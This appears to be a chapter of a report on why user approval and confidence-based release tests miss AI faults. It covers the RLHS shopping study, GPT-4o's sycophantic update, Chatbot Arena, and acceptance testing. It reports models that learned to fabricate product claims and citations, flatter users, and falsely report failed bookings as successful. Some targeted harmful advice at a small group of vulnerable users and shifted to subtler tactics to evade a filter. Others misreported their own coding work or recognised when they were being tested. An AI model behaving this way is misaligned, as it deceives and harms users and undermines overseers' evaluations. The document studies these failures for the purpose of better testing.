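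### Chatbots that had the facts

The objection about missing information doesn't apply to the shopping experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), because the chatbot could see the product details the shopper needed. The researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. A larger language model played the shopper and judged which of two conversations was better. For one version of the chatbot, it judged them right after deciding what to buy, while for the other it first learned whether the product had the feature.

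The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each participant rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. In the table, benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

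| Outcome for human shoppers | Trained on feedback before the result | Trained on feedback after the result |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that relied on the first rating to decide which chatbot to deploy would have had no good reason to prefer the second chatbot. It might even have narrowly chosen the first, whose customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. Participants read replies generated in advance for only ten scenarios, so the exact figures may not carry over to real shops. But the raters were real people, and like the simulated shopper, they had to rate the advice before they could see its result.

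Much the same team examined the chatbots' claims in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Before training on satisfaction, a model said a product had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where its information didn't specify, and in 11.8% of cases where its information ruled the feature out. After training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's claims had come to depend much less on what its information supported, although the probabilities it assigned internally suggest that it had not become confused about the products.

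If that is generally true, a developer might catch such errors by comparing a model's claims with its internal probabilities. However, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that as training for persuasion continued, models produced more obvious fabrications but became worse at recognising them. Outside checkers might catch these fabrications more easily than the subtle errors in Wen and colleagues' study, but the model itself would be a poor checker.

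Evidence from widely available models is harder to interpret. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only learned to continue text and 56.7% in those with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in most of the others. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the sources existed, favoured the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

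A tester who counts references without looking them up would probably make the same choice. But Naboulsi concludes that approval training is only a possible cause. Fabrication did not rise most on the predicted questions, and models that have learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because a user asks for some. Settling this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

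### Paid annotators and end users

Developers also train on feedback from a chatbot's users, who, unlike the raters discussed so far, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation with the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model might do with that information. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, later helped write the critique of Wen and colleagues.

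The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on these reactions over several rounds. Some simulated users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some asked political questions. Others wanted to book a trip and did not see that the booking tool had failed.

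Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful urges, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also appeared after similar training in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers varied the share who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their character. It encouraged harmful behaviour mainly with those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

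Such a model would be very hard for a confidence gate to stop. A panel of 50 randomly chosen testers has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. If the panel does include one, that tester approves of the harmful advice, which raises the model's score, and the other testers see nothing wrong.

Standard tests may not reveal the harmful behaviour either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model trained on the filtered data replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling,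 which the filter was less likely to catch.

These experiments show what a model can learn from user feedback, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Repeating the study with real users would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, ethically difficult.

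Paid annotators are harder for a model to exploit individually, because they usually judge answers to someone else's question and the model has no information about who will rate its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study did. This protection weakens if annotators hold their own conversations with the model. Williams and colleagues expect the harmful effects they found to get worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user.

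Users are also more likely to react at some points in a conversation than at others. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to attract thumbs-ups would learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta's engineers concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

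Unlike annotators, users may find out whether the answer worked. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, for example, became much better judges once they learned what they had bought. User feedback is therefore probably most dangerous as a training signal where results arrive late or never, and where some users welcome bad advice. Chandna and colleagues note that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products, but they question how much the same thing happens with ordinary annotators.

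### Rewarding accurate confidence

Where the correct answer is available, developers can reward correctness instead of approval. But *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing, since a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. The model then has no reason to express doubt, and users see the same confidence in every answer.

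*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence costs 1. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

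p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, so the model does best to report its uncertainty honestly. At p = 0.6, for example, claiming certainty gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36. When the model reports honestly, its average reward is p², which rises with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

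The form of the penalty matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probabilities, could reward deliberate mistakes because it has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, while an answer the model was sure was wrong, given with zero confidence, would score 0. This may be less of a danger in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observes that earlier experiments with exploitable rewards found no concrete evidence that models exploited them on practical datasets when training covered correctness and calibration together. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

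All these methods need known correct answers during training, so they suit mathematics better than advice about a career or a quarrel. They may also put a model at a disadvantage at the gate. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers worded as certain, so testers who can't check the answers may prefer a rival model whose answers are always worded that way.

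## Two cases in which user preference shaped a release

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' approval, then released it largely because users approved of it. Chatbot Arena influences releases less directly, through public votes that can help a developer decide which of several finished versions to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. After launching it in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. The April 2025 version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

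OpenAI's review included offline evaluations, which tested candidates on fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model in spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, though mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran a small A/B test that recorded users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

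The April update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that the new reward and other changes, including some to memory and training data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company knows how much the thumbs data contributed.

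The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted the same reactions that OpenAI had just trained the model to attract. The offline evaluations may have missed it because, as Naveed and Fain found, a sycophantic model can do as well as others on neutrally worded questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

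The only warning came from the spot checks. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers were right in this case, but one case doesn't show how much weight such doubts deserve in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, blocking all of those would stop many good releases. Their impressions were valuable here because they were the only evidence from people judging the model's overall manner rather than from a score.

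The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. User feedback, which had helped to cause the problem, therefore also helped to expose it. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain why the small test had gone differently. Perhaps people give a thumbs-up to a single reply, but need to use a model for a while before they notice that it praises everything.

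OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence against the model is hard to quantify. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Outsiders would probably never hear about a blocked launch, so they can't easily tell whether the promise has changed any decisions.

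This is strong evidence that a confidence gate can fail even at a company with many other checks, because OpenAI itself says it launched the model based on positive user signals. But one case doesn't show how often such gates fail. OpenAI also didn't publish the A/B results, so it is unknown how strongly users preferred the flattering version.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat describes an unusually strong reaction from users, who organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised GPT-4o's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

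OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In response to their feedback, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users controls over qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. In January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day.

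The 0.1% figure may understate how many people were attached to GPT-4o, since it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If the figure refers to all ChatGPT users, and one in twenty pays, about 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o each day.

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called it a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

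These users weren't necessarily asking for flattery, since OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before their campaign began, and a warm manner can help with creative work. But the campaign shows that approval can keep a system in use as well as get it released, and that a small, determined group can have more influence than an average satisfaction score would give it. Letting users set the tone may reduce the pressure to find one personality that suits everyone. It could also let some users choose a more agreeable adviser than is good for them, if a warmer system also agrees with them more.

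### How developers now test for sycophancy

Some developers now report sycophancy among their release tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering, where lower is better. If the GPT-4o in this comparison was the version ChatGPT used after the rollback, undoing the April update still left a good deal of sycophancy.

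A model can reduce its sycophancy score by disagreeing more, so it helps to measure the opposite fault too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, which had only modest effects on its behaviour but is a reason for some caution about the scores.

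OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests for several related faults in a model released in September. In one test, simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and OpenAI checks whether its replies encourage emotional reliance. Others check whether the model misreports its work on a coding task or fails to mention that its search tool is unavailable. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool about ten times as often. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke these faults, so they should be much rarer in ordinary use.

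OpenAI also uses user feedback in a way that doesn't reward the model for pleasing people. It collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, gives them to the new model, and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The users' reports provide difficult questions, but whether the model passes depends on a separate fact check. The test can't include conversations in which the user never noticed the error, and a confidence gate is most likely to miss those errors.

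### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote in comparisons of anonymous models, began in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. By its own count, it has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. On the Elo-style scale, these ratings predict that

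P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400)).

Developers commonly use the same formula, in different units, to fit reward models. A 17-point lead implies winning about 52% of votes, a 38-point lead about 55%, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

The method can rank models without comparing every pair directly. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, it infers that A would beat C. It assumes that the votes on each model are a fair sample, and Singh and colleagues argue that private testing breaks this assumption.

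### Private tests before a release

Developers can enter unreleased models in the Arena under code names, which LMArena says helps them "learn about what to release publicly". Singh and colleagues point out that a developer often ends up with several versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a ranking like the Arena's can settle the choice between them.

Singh and colleagues analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27 private variants on the ranking between January and March 2025, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. A developer could test many variants, publish the best score and keep the others private. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the same ranking, and they disclose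 this.

To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Two of these scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points. If these margins are 95% confidence intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is 1.1 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. The 38-point gap between the different versions is 2.2 times its standard error and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. Chance may have widened the gap, because the researchers reported the highest and lowest scores they obtained.

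The researchers simulated the effect of testing more variants, but they describe the results inconsistently. They write in one place that testing 10 variants raises the expected best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The revised version of the paper still has both figures. They can't both be right for the same simulation, because extra attempts never lower the expected maximum. The first figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. Neither figure shows how much Meta gained, because that depends on how much its own variants differed.

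Private tests also give a developer data. The researchers increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one. They then trained models with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. The win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so a model can apparently get much better at what Arena visitors ask for without getting much better in general.

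### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted some recommendations but rejected most of the criticism. It denied having a secret policy, since it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more because they built more. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

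Some of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the ranking, because the calculation left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully open. LMArena put the correct share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' revised paper attributes 29.7% of the data to such open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open ones, for a total of 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on this point.

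LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain from training on Arena data may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena ratings, but the objection is reasonable because that correlation might weaken for models trained to do well on this kind of question.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores don't indicate different performance because their confidence intervals overlap. (It gave the lower score as 1054, not 1052.) It dismissed the simulation because the size of the gain depends on the spread of scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 tests inflated the winner's rating by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this error shrank to zero as new votes came in.

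A rough calculation gives a figure of similar size. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would appear about 14 points better than it is. If the site collected another 9,000 votes on the winner and counted all 12,000 equally, an error of 11 points would fall to less than 3. Even an 11-point error corresponds to winning only 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent.

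### Why fresh votes don't remove appeal

LMArena's technical note on the simulation, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck in the votes from real differences between variants. It calls the real differences "not a problem", because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Fresh votes address the objection about noise, but "best" here means most preferred, and new voters share many of the earlier voters' tastes. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points. The top one would be about 40 points above the average, and would keep that lead however many people voted. If reliability accounted for a quarter of the variance, and differences in appeal unrelated to reliability accounted for the rest, only about 10 of those 40 points would come from reliability on average.

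Nobody has measured how much Meta's variants differed in reliability and how much in charm, so the winner might have won mainly because it was more reliable or mainly because it was more charming. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain in rating must come from a substantial improvement in the model, which is true only if every change that wins votes counts as an improvement.

The site's operators seem to accept this definition. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Their position is consistent, since the ranking is meant to measure preference, and people's preferences contain information about quality. The problem arises when a developer or buyer treats the rating as a measure of reliability.

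The evidence is therefore weaker than in the GPT-4o case. It shows that developers tested many variants privately and that the site's operators encouraged them to use the results when deciding what to release. It doesn't show which variant any company would have released without the votes, or that the choice made any model less reliable.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 it emerged that the Llama 4 model on the Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version Meta had customised for human preference, not the one it had released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said they would add the downloadable version to the ranking, and began revising their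 rules.

More votes couldn't have corrected this error, because voters were rating a different model. Someone who chose the downloadable version because of the Arena score was relying on the popularity of a model they couldn't get.

The episode is also direct evidence that at least one developer treated human preference as a separate target and built a version to meet it. Meta may have had good reasons to release a different version, since a style that wins a single comparison can be tiresome in daily use or unsuitable for developers building their own products. The operators didn't say in their statement which changes won votes or whether those changes reduced accuracy.

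### Style control

The ranking's founders had already tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced *style control*, which takes account of an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (weight × difference in feature).

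The votes determine the weights and the strengths together. For example, suppose A leads B by 40 points in the ordinary ranking, but 25 of those points come from A's answers usually being longer. With style control, A leads by 15.

This changed the rankings considerably. According to Arena, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. The small models had apparently owed much of their popularity to presentation. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o for first place.

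In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the correction to emotional tone. According to Arena, their method counts emojis and grades each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They warn that the analysis is observational, so a positive tone might win votes partly because better answers tend to be more positive.

Corrections like these can therefore discount some of an answer's quality along with its length, when a good explanation needs to be long. They also miss any feature that no one has chosen to count. Neither correction adjusts for agreement with the user, which was one of the best predictors of annotators' choices in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, so a model that flattered people in short, plain paragraphs would keep its advantage.

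The right correction also varies with the task. In August 2025, the site's operators went back to the ordinary formula for ranking models that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, OpenAI instead deducts a fixed 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. This penalty doesn't depend on voters' tastes, but OpenAI has to choose its size.

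New ways of collecting votes can introduce further biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added both effects to its formula in May, when it began counting these votes.

### The Arena's rules in 2026

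Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each developer. The site has adopted neither. Under Arena's rules as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test several variants of an unreleased model if the site has capacity. They receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant before its test is complete. But once the test of a public model has begun, its developer can't stop the test or keep the score off the ranking.

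Arena has done more to address noise. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if people voted on the model anonymously before its release, and it removes the label once enough new votes arrive. LMArena had first proposed the label only for developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel, and would have required 2,000 new votes to remove it. The current rule applies to every model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

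The rules also address the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. To get a score for a model that is available early on Arena, a developer must publicly promise to release it more widely within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose the system prompt for a public model, and so adjust its manner without retraining it. The October version no longer mentions this option.

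Under these rules, a developer can still choose the most charming of many variants, as long as it releases that variant. Some of Arena's newer rankings could make charm less decisive, because they depend less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signals such as whether people download the files a model produces, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

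Signals from real work need careful design too. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. A model therefore earned no credit for being right the first time and got more chances to pass if it made more mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it can judge. Some other signals still depend on what users notice, since a person may download a file with a hidden error as readily as a correct one.

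## What user acceptance tests can and cannot show

Organisations that buy or commission software usually run an *acceptance test* before they start using it. End users, or the customer on their behalf, run the test after the developer's technical checks, which should have shown that the components work separately and together. The acceptance test should show whether people can do their jobs with the software.

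The customer and the developer agree on acceptance criteria beforehand, ideally in the contract. Testers then follow scripts, each with a starting point, steps and an expected result. For example, a clerk at an insurance company might open a particular claim, approve it and check that the software pays the claimant £412.50. The clerk records a pass or a fail, the developer fixes the serious failures, and a manager signs a document accepting the software.

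The clerk's confidence has little influence on this kind of test, because someone wrote down the expected result before the clerk saw the screen. Some acceptance tests don't need a user. In its instruction on testing, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2020) tells its programmes to automate user acceptance tests as far as possible, but it also has real operators work through complete scenarios in a controlled setting.

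Test scripts are harder to write for AI systems that produce text. A chatbot may summarise the same claim differently each time, and many of the summaries may be acceptable. The easiest solution is to write "an accurate and useful summary" as the expected result and let the clerk decide whether each summary passes. The form looks the same, but the test has become a confidence gate. The insurer could avoid this if, before anyone reads a summary, it lists the facts that every summary must contain.

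### What a small pilot can detect

Even a tester who notices every mistake needs many trials to show that a system seldom fails. If it fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures drops below 5% at 299 trials. A tester therefore needs about 300 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the maximum failure rate gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed, so a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

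Suppose a fault affects one interaction in 1,000. The table shows the chance that users notice it at least once during a pilot, depending on whether they recognise it every time it occurs or only three times in ten.

| Interactions in the pilot | Users recognise every fault | Users recognise three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

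Missed errors also weaken the conclusions from a pilot without complaints. If users recognise three in ten faults, 300 interactions without a complaint show only that the failure rate is probably below 3.3%, rather than below 1% as they would if users recognised every fault. To make even this correction, the organisation needs to know the recognition rate. It can't learn this from complaints alone, but it can estimate it using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the test material.

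These figures hold only if the interactions are independent and resemble real use. Ten employees who each try a system 20 times will probably make many similar requests. If results from the same employee have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 interactions provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. A pilot with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 7%, rather than above 1.5%.

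Deliberately choosing difficult tasks can help much more than adding ordinary ones. Suppose the one-in-1,000 fault occurs only in claims that involve two insurers, which make up 1% of all claims, and affects a tenth of those. A pilot of 200 claims from the usual mix would include about two claims of this kind. Testing 30 of them would give a 96% chance of producing the fault. But someone has to suspect that these claims are difficult, and volunteers who choose their own tasks may never try one.

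Comparing two good systems also takes more checking than most users would do. A tester has to check about 430 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

### Medical devices and errors users don't notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a kind of user test in which satisfaction can't make up for a dangerous mistake. Under its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a manufacturer identifies *critical tasks*, in which a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm, and defines success for each one. Representative users then perform all of these tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions.

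The test has to capture mistakes whether or not users know they made them. If a patient sets the wrong dose, that is a problem even if the patient then praises the device. FDA also has manufacturers collect users' own assessments of the critical tasks, which may help explain why a mistake happened. But the results should still show no mistakes that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or make less likely.

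The person running the test doesn't help the participants. They can consult the instructions if they would have them in real use, but nobody tells them to. They don't describe their thoughts aloud, because people don't normally do that when using a device. The manufacturer's employees can take part only in rare cases. An office pilot in which enthusiasts volunteer and the vendor's trainer answers their questions would break several of these rules. In its advice on earlier design tests, FDA warns that unusually capable, careful or well-trained participants can make problems seem rarer or less important than they are.

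FDA generally recommends testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as 15 health workers and 15 patients. A mistake that 10% of users would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but a mistake that 1% would make has only a 14% chance. Even if all 15 perform a task correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The test is therefore much better at finding common design faults than at proving that mistakes are rare. FDA partly compensates by having manufacturers consider rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm and include them in the test according to the risk.

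A manufacturer that changes a device may have to test it again. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* describes how the evidence it submits depends on whether the change affects critical tasks. If the change affects them but the existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can consider explaining this with objective evidence instead of running a new test, according to RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*.

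The same approach could work for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, but it would be hard to know which changes matter. Steyvers and colleagues found that a surer tone makes people more confident in an answer, so an update that only makes the chatbot sound surer could make a nurse less likely to question a wrong dose.

### Silent trials

Hospitals can also test a system without letting users' impressions affect the result. In a *silent trial*, an AI system analyses the scans or records of current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output, so its mistakes can't affect treatment. Researchers later compare the output with the patients' confirmed diagnoses, so a confident tone or an attractive layout can't improve the system's score.

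Silent trials can be large because they take none of the users' time. A department that reads 150 scans a day would collect 3,000 cases in 20 days, enough to test for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Establishing the right answers can take much longer, because some diagnoses become clear only after months. If the doctor and the system both miss a disease, the patient may never have another test, so the error can remain hidden.

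A silent trial also can't show what staff would do with the output. Doctors might accept the system's few mistakes or ignore its correct warnings. To find out, the hospital still needs a test with users, preferably one that records their decisions as well as their opinions.

### Military tests and trust scores

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) uses the Patriot missile-defence system to show the danger of relying on past successes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information.

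Tests before the war included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features the tests lacked. If a fault affected one flight in 10,000, 500 test flights would have only a 5% chance of revealing it. The successful interceptions were poor evidence that the system would spare friendly aircraft, because hitting missiles is a different task.

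DoD's (2024) manual on operational tests of AI systems lists user confidence as one of many things to assess. Testers also measure how often a system does its task correctly and how often it does something unintended. They assess whether users can predict its actions, including outside its normal operating conditions, and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Some of the evidence comes from test data that the developer never sees, including examples unlike the training data.

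The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI because DoD considers the test procedures too immature, so it is a useful model for testing a chatbot but not an official procedure. DoD's newer *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together as neither comprehensive nor mature. It also warns that the performance of "black box" components is unknown in untested scenarios.

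Buyers sometimes make independent testing impossible without realising it. *We're Not Done Yet*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, describes agencies that gave their data to a vendor and forgot to keep some back for testing. Vendors also keep their training and validation processes private unless the contract requires otherwise. Under DoD's manual, testers help prepare contracts so that they can get access to the models, the training data and enough detail to check the developer's results.

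Some military testers measure trust. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, developed a questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Respondents rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. Four are about their understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about its performance, such as "The system performs consistently".

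Razin and Alexander argue that testers should compare users' trust in a system with how far the system deserves it, and that designers shouldn't necessarily try to maximise trust. A high TOAST score therefore isn't enough to pass a system without separate evidence that it is reliable. Razin and Alexander also note that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, which gives vendors a reason to present a high score as a success in itself.

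In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested how TOAST scores change with experience. They had 294 people sort images of bullets and empty casings with an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. At first, participants could overrule any of its decisions. TOAST scores fell significantly among people with the 60% version and stayed about the same among those with the 90% version. The scores therefore responded to a large difference in reliability.

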